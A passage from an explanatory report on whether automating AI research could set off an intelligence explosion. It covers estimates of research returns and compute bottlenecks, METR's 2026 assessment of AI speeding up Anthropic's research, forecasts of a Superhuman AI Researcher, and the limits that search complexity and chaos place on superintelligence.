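| Programs that solve logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gave the most weight to its estimate for image recognition, which is closest to modern AI research. That estimate used data from 2012 to 2022 and the number of researchers in the field, and it ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. It was about the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of automated AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to operate each one.

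Forethought then adjusted the figures for what the data left out. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, might double *r*, and so might new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. But past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not, so Forethought lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2. Each adjustment is a judgement, and each is large enough to move *r* across the threshold.

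### How large the speed-up might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turned such estimates into a simulation. The simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times as fast, which increases its research labour 900-fold. Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and there is about a 60% chance that progress then accelerates further. Software can become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limit. Forethought says its figure for this limit involves a fair amount of guesswork.

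| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A year's worth of progress here includes gains from both software and additional chips. Forethought assumes that software produced half of recent progress, so getting three years' worth of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

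Much of the speed-up in this simulation comes from the initial jump. In the model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is 30 doublings away, *r* falls to 1 after only five doublings. Progress then begins to slow, but it is already very fast. Change could be dramatic even if *r* is below 1 from the start. In an example from Forethought's earlier paper, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. A takeoff could therefore be rapid without being a true explosion, if automating research made it much faster at the outset and superintelligence did not require many more doublings.

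### Estimates from 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's first paper, so the review is not a fully independent check. It cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, but only the 90% range for language models lies entirely above 1.

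Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it down. But their calculation uses a λ of 1.4, which means doubling the workforce would make research 2.6 times as fast. Most models rule this out. With the same *r* and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the way the standard model counts researchers. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do hold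 up research. If only the share of tasks grows, an AI company has to spread the same computing power over more and more of them. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

The computing power AI needs for a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. For efficiency, this gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for the share of tasks is 3.45, but its range also extends below 1. When Tadepalli simulated the uncertainty in all the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are uncertain and come from the past. The model also leaves out any limit on the computing power available for experiments.

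An *r* of 1.07 counts as explosive, but the acceleration would be slight. If the first doubling took six months, the tenth would still take four months. With an *r* of 0.95, the tenth would take a little over eight months. The size of the initial jump therefore matters more for the first thousandfold gain (about ten doublings) than whether *r* is just above or just below 1.

### Where gains in efficiency come from

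Most of these estimates treat gains in efficiency as the result of research effort. A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its author's own view, argues that this is often wrong. The author's best guess is that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year, though the factor could be anywhere from 2 to 50. At that rate, training would have become a million times as efficient in the roughly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Yet the algorithms behind the two models don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

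Better data explains part of it. Developers have replaced raw text from the web with carefully filtered text and text written by other models. They also train small models to imitate larger ones. One of these, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated, with about 3% of the training compute. But a developer has to build the larger model first, so imitation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities without improving the best models.

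Other gains appear only when developers train larger models. The essay cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but this is a long extrapolation because none of the experiments went beyond 10^18. A company that adopted the transformer once and then just bought more chips would seem to make steady software progress without any new ideas. This kind of progress would stop if the company's stock of chips stayed fixed.

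These findings have opposite effects on estimates of *r*. Several earlier estimates assumed that efficiency tripled each year (1.6 doublings). Replacing that figure with a tenfold gain (3.3 doublings) would by itself roughly double *r*. But if much of the gain came from larger training runs, research effort explains less of it and *r* should be lower. The author came to think an explosion was less likely, but did not rule it out. AIs might still make progress without larger training runs if they could keep creating better training tasks for their successors.

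### The compute objection

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute, the computing power available for training, running and testing models. If compute stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, the additional researchers may have to queue for chips. Tom Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with a standard formula from economics:

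pace of research = [½ × *C*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

*C* is compute and *L* is research labour, both equal to 1 today, and the halves give them equal weight. The parameter ρ determines how easily one can replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and a shortage of compute limits the pace however much labour is added. If compute stays at today's level while *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero, so the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, this ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace. If ρ is −1, it is only twice today's pace.

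| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates of ρ for labour and physical capital elsewhere in the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson was responding to an Epoch AI article that used a value of about −0.4 from American manufacturing and concluded that a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

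The ceilings depend heavily on the assumption that compute and labour have equal weights. With ρ at −0.2, giving compute a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to under 8, and giving it a weight of one third raises it to 243. Even without a ceiling, fixed compute weakens the feedback loop. In the last row of the table, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only ten times as fast, which halves the effective *r*, so an *r* of 1.9 would become 0.95. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes an adjustment for compute.

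A 32-fold limit on how much research could speed up would still permit a rapid takeoff. At that pace, a doubling that takes six months today would take less than six days. But once research reached the limit, ideas would keep getting harder to find and the pace could no longer rise, so each doubling would take longer than the last.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During this period, researchers became much more expensive relative to compute. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using much more compute per researcher, while the ratio should change little at a company that can't.

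Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which means that when the price of researchers relative to compute doubled, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. If that estimate is right, compute and labour are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

Their other specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so companies may need tests near full size. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers are useless without more experiments. In that case, an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software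 improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The results differ so much because a unit of compute became cheaper while a near-full-size experiment became more expensive, since the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies also shifted spending from staff to compute. If compute is the relevant input, they spent more on something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it was replacing labour. If experiments are the relevant input, they spent more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

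The data are too weak to decide between these interpretations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments, which is one of the quantities the second specification needs to measure. The baseline estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently. Companies may also have bought more chips because larger models worked better, rather than to replace researchers.

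### Davidson's reply

Davidson published his reply a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, but it covers both versions of the objection. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Their estimates also reflect the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. In the long run, people tend to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, which brings ρ closer to zero. Fast-thinking AIs might do this within weeks.

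Davidson's best argument is that better software lets companies run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments would then grow along with the AI workforce. This doesn't help if companies need experiments close to the size of their largest models, because they would use the same efficiency gains to make those models more capable. Davidson doubts they do. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much compute, and AIs might learn to extrapolate even further.

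He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. This is a good point against the strictest version of the objection, but Epoch AI's analysis weakens it. Larger training runs may have produced much of the measured progress by making old ideas more valuable, which could have hidden a slowdown in new ideas.

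Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress to more than ten times today's pace by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the process. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this range on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could deny that the maximum speed is so high. Within his range, limited compute would matter little early on but could stop an explosion after software had improved by a few orders of magnitude.

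Davidson and the Epoch AI author both think progress would speed up if AI automated AI research, and their estimates of how likely an extreme speed-up is are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could bring a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute within a year. The Epoch AI author, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of software progress of the same size.

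### How to measure *r* and the elasticity

AI companies publish figures on how much they use AI, but these don't show whether automated research would keep accelerating. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Agents could run all day on work that adds little, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the figure is neither a measure of effective research labour nor an estimate of *r*.

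To estimate *r* directly, a company could hold training compute fixed, let a team improve a model for a year, and record how much additional work each doubling of efficiency took, making sure to count the work of AI agents as well as people. Tadepalli would start with the rate of efficiency progress in the best models, because learning it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his simulations, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulated cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

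Researchers could also retrain old and new models at several sizes. A new method that is ten times as efficient at every size would still help if compute were fixed, but one whose advantage appears only in larger models would help much less. Researchers could separate the contributions of data and algorithms by training the old algorithm on new data and the new algorithm on old data. Epoch AI suggests running similar experiments with much more compute than researchers have used so far, and studying how compute shortages affect progress.

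To measure the elasticity, a company could randomly assign different amounts of compute and AI labour to teams working on similar problems. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials of this kind. Current estimates rely partly on guesses. AI researchers interviewed by the AI Futures Project thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. With equal weights and a ρ of 0, the formula gives a 68% slowdown, so if the researchers are right, compute matters less than equal weights imply.

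Such a trial would have to vary the inputs widely. With ten times the labour and the same compute, research would be 3.2 times as fast if ρ were 0 and 2.8 times as fast if ρ were −0.2, a difference that a small trial could easily miss. With a million times the labour, research would be 1,000 times as fast if ρ were 0 and 24 times as fast if ρ were −0.2.

Only a few companies have enough compute to test whether results from small models hold in the largest ones. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how quickly their algorithms improve. They also want to know how the companies divide research spending among human researchers, experiments and automated researchers, because outsiders cannot estimate the returns to research well without those figures.

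## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders see some of these figures. Staff from METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers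 and AI use.

### The trend in benchmark scores

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Globaia, which charts AI progress, Epoch AI's original index estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several benchmarks, so models can be compared even when the best ones get nearly full marks on older tests. The units are arbitrary. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's index.

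On Anthropic's version, its best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as many. METR also tried other ways of analysing the data:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, released and internal | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
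| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, some of its later gains came from catching up, and 1.4 is the more accurate figure. But if other companies tuned their earlier models to do well on these benchmarks, the old scores were too high and 1.4 understates the acceleration.

The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when internal models are included.

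Nearly all of this evidence concerns well-specified tasks, because a benchmark needs questions whose answers can be marked. There is no answer key for deciding which research question deserves a month of computing time. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, therefore thinks it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions, which makes it harder to measure differences between the newest models.

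### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life".

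The benchmark trend cannot confirm the 80% figure because it gives one average pace for the whole period since October 2025, and according to METR, the main cause of the acceleration changed during that period. Any evidence that other factors drove it at first and AI drives it now would have to come from inside the company.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version. It had the right to redact anything not already public, and said that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

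METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny lists other facts relevant to METR's independence. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is too high or too low, but outsiders cannot check the most important part of it.

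### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic treats an AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress as a warning threshold. In April 2026, the company estimated that AI's effect was well short of a doubling. In its public risk report that August, it said AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

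METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement could still be literally true on METR's central figures, because progress had doubled but AI was responsible for only part of the gain. A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3.

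Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker. In May, METR (2026) criticized the company's February report for relying on a small staff survey with a misleading count of the answers, and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Surveys of this kind are unreliable anyway. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

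### Why 1.7 times the progress takes more than 1.7 times the productivity

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about the same figure if the causes of the speedup multiply one another, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's lower figure of 1.3 and 2.4 for its upper figure of 3.

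Making staff 1.7 times as productive would not be enough to achieve this, because research also needs compute. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of staff)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

If compute stays the same, only the first term matters:

| Speed-up of staff | Speed-up of research |
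|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times |

The productivity required may be even higher than this. Some AI progress comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance does little to speed up. If these runs supply half of all progress and continue at their old pace, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. By the same formula, staff would then have to be almost five times as productive.

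In July, Kwa estimated productivity at Anthropic directly. The company had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then under the standard economic model they are √8, or 2.8, times as productive. The estimate hardly changes whether or not coding can easily replace other research work.

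It does change if the new code is worth less than the old. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people may now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Allowing for AI code that is 1.8 times as long, Kwa got a range of about 1.8 to 2.1. His best guess was 2.5, which under the formula also means research goes about 1.7 times as fast.

That agrees with the AI Futures Project's figure only if one ignores the contribution of larger training runs. If one includes it, METR's estimate implies a much bigger rise in productivity than Kwa found. The difference might be due to progress since July, or to AI's help with tasks other than coding, which Kwa left out. In a company survey in the spring, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Greenblatt's organisation,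 Redwood Research, argues that this is very unlikely if it means that AI was as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast.

### The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose, working alone, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, with even odds that it would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters in the update now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

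They used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations:

| What they extrapolated | When it predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The extra speed-up that came with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
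| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| The full AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on data about Anthropic, much of it from Anthropic itself. The last row needs particular caution because, in August, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Keeping only the few simulations that predicted it correctly makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, they may have been right for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

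The forecasts also changed a lot, and METR's assessment was the biggest single reason. Before that change, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave January 2030 as Lifland's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers. One method in the update assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that programmers would become replaceable at a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unassisted speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or until May 2028. The growth rate is uncertain, and doubling every three and a half months would bring the date forward to November 2027.

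### Progress compared with "AI 2027"

A 1.7-fold speed-up is about five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, but progress on most other measures has been slower than the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90%.

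Progress fell furthest short of the scenario on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation was also behind schedule, but its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as companies using coding agents more like employees, were on pace. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the takeoff it places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

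In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's effect on research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. Nine months later, they estimated that it was five months ahead of schedule. AI may have become much more useful to researchers during 2026, estimates of its usefulness may be too noisy to date a takeoff to within a year, or both.

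### A lasting loop or a single jump

In September 2026, Anthropic published ratings of how much of the work its model Claude did in 378 kinds of research task. In March, Claude led 1% of this work, meaning that it did most of the task and a person approved the result. By August it led 26%, but none of the work was fully automated. There is therefore no trend yet in full automation, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would require. Some sceptics also doubt that automating research tasks would lead to a takeoff.

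Narayanan does not think the chart shows that an intelligence explosion is near, because delegating tasks is not the same as automating them, and automating tasks does not automate the whole process of research. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He also points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. A company can see productivity immediately but real progress only later, so it can end up optimising for productivity instead. METR's estimate partly answers this concern, because it measures improvements in the models rather than how busy the staff are. But it measures them on well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best.

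The futurist Ramez Naam also took the sceptical side on recursive self-improvement in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, an article on Noah Smith's blog in late September 2026. The question in his title is a fair one for anyone who thinks AI already does much of the research. METR reported six weeks later that progress had roughly doubled. That is a large effect, but well short of an explosion.

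The rate of progress can also double without a loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and trained them more by trial and error. This new method appears to have caused the acceleration. METR's baseline begins at about that time, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one, but it could have a similar explanation. In a *Scheme* article summarised by Globaia, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman argue that a single jump fits METR's data as well as a loop does. If the jump came from one larger training run and the real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030. METR found that training compute did not grow unusually fast, which is evidence against a larger training run as the cause, but not against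 other one-off improvements.

We can tell these possibilities apart by watching how the pace changes. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models take about 6.2 months to gain 15 points, which took a year at the old rate. The table shows how long the next 15-point gains would take in three cases. Each gain takes 20% longer than the last in the fading case and 20% less time in the self-sustaining case.

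| Months for each 15 points | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump to a new steady pace | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Loop that fades | 6.2 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Self-sustaining loop | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

A shrinking interval would not be enough on its own. Companies are also adding chips and staff, so one would have to show that the pace kept rising after accounting for both, and that returns to research stayed high enough to sustain that rise. A point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at every level, so it would help to find the same pattern in another measure, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If AI drives the process, the time between one model and the better one it helps to build should also get shorter.

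There are some early signs of a feedback loop. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further acceleration in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is consistent with a strengthening loop, but both numbers are rough judgements.

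The possibilities should be easier to distinguish by the end of 2027. If the current pace holds, Anthropic's best models will gain about 29 points during the year. The AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years' worth of progress at the old rate, or 60 to 75 points.

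## What greater intelligence cannot do without time and experiments

Someone can expect superintelligence soon and still doubt that it could do nearly anything. It would have to search for answers, work from imperfect measurements, wait for experiments and deal with people. Some of these limits leave far more room to exceed human ability than others. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, quotes the best-known statement of the opposite view. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the entire future.

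### Searching for an answer

In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker argued that raw speed barely helps when the number of possible answers grows exponentially. Suppose a scientific theory consists of *n* yes-or-no choices, giving 2^*n* possible theories. If a computer can check every theory with 50 choices in a year, one a thousand times as fast can check every theory with about 60 in the same time, because ten more choices multiply the number of theories by 1,024. If the true theory has 200 choices, neither computer will find it by checking them all.

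The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to a machine that tries every possibility. Pinker himself said that scientists succeed by exploring the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to lie, and that this takes quality of thought, not just speed. Aaronson's sped-up Einstein already had Einstein's talent for such shortcuts. Aaronson explained that he didn't imagine an AI with better ones because he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible. The search argument therefore counts against superintelligence only if human shortcuts are already close to the best possible, and Pinker gave no reason to believe that.

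Route planning shows how much computing a better method can save. A driver who has to visit 20 cities and return home can choose from about 6 × 10^16 routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need almost two years to try them all, and a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only two more cities in a similar time. But in 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that builds the best long route from the best shorter ones. It needs about 400 million steps for 20 cities, which would take the slower computer less than a second. By 2006, researchers using even better methods had found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that no route was shorter.

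Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require, sets limits on shortcuts. Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every large case of the route problem, or of thousands of problems equivalent to it. Nobody has proved this, and even if it is true, a program might quickly solve nearly all the cases that come up in practice. For many of these problems it could also find nearly optimal answers, although for some even a rough answer would be hard to find.

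Mathematicians have proved other limits outright. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. In a version of chess that allows boards of any size, the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. A superintelligence could not overcome either limit, but chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without playing perfectly.

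Pinker's arithmetic fits encryption best, because designers try to choose ciphers that can't be broken faster than by trying every key. Guessing a thousand times faster only has the effect of shortening a 128-bit key by about ten bits. A superintelligence might be no better than anyone else at guessing such a key. It would do better to look for a mistake in the software or an employee willing to hand over the key.

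### Predicting a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially. If errors double every *T* days, then

length of a useful forecast = *T* × log₂(largest tolerable error / error at the start).

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by ten doublings, or about 20 days. Extending it another 20 days would require measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones. Better thinking can remove errors in the calculation, but it cannot supply missing measurements.

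AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

Two days is a realistic doubling time for large-scale errors in weather forecasts. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates 1.5 to 2.3 days for several AI weather models. But 20 extra days is still too high, because small errors grow faster than large ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) recounts that early simulations of the whole atmosphere gave a doubling time of about five days, whereas the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that errors at the scale of a thunderstorm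 double in minutes. These small errors then spread to larger scales. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) explains how this can limit how far ahead a forecast can reach, however small the initial errors are, and cites estimates of between 7 and 14 days for the atmosphere.

The last column below shows the effect using an invented rate, where each halving of the starting error adds 30% less time than the one before.

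| Improvement in measurements | Extra days if errors always double in two days | Extra days if each halving buys 30% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 32 times | 10 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 6.5 |
| 1 million times | 40 | 6.7 |

In the last column, no improvement short of perfection could ever add a full seven days.

### What AI has added to weather forecasts

AI has improved weather forecasts considerably, but this limit remains. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company's model can give an extra day of warning before a cyclone. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reported in September that the model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center that year, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. An extra day is very useful to a city that has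 to evacuate, but it is only a small step towards the perfect prediction Laplace imagined.

Today's neural networks forecast the weather after training on about 40 years of records, although some experts had thought that forecasting from past data alone was hopeless. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that it would take 10^30 years of records. That estimate was for a method in which a forecaster finds a past day almost identical to today and sees what happened next. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how the weather changes, and they can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to similar storms elsewhere.

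Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that the models benefit from ignoring detail. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without reproducing the errors that grow from them. One version of the AI system Pangu-Weather predicts in 24-hour steps and made useful forecasts 9.3 days ahead, while the version with one-hour steps made them only 2.0 days ahead.

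The estimate of 10^30 years may have been reasonable for the method it was based on, but it gave little information about other methods. Claims that a superintelligence could never do something often have the same weakness. Even so, the new models have not made useful daily forecasts a month ahead.

It may be possible to forecast large weather patterns more than two weeks ahead. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions given to DeepMind's GraphCast model until its forecast matched what happened afterwards. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer tests some skill remained after 33 days. But they had to know the outcome to find the right adjustments, and nobody knows how to find them in time for a real forecast. When they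 gave the same adjusted conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21% at best, which suggests that many of the adjustments made up for GraphCast's own flaws.

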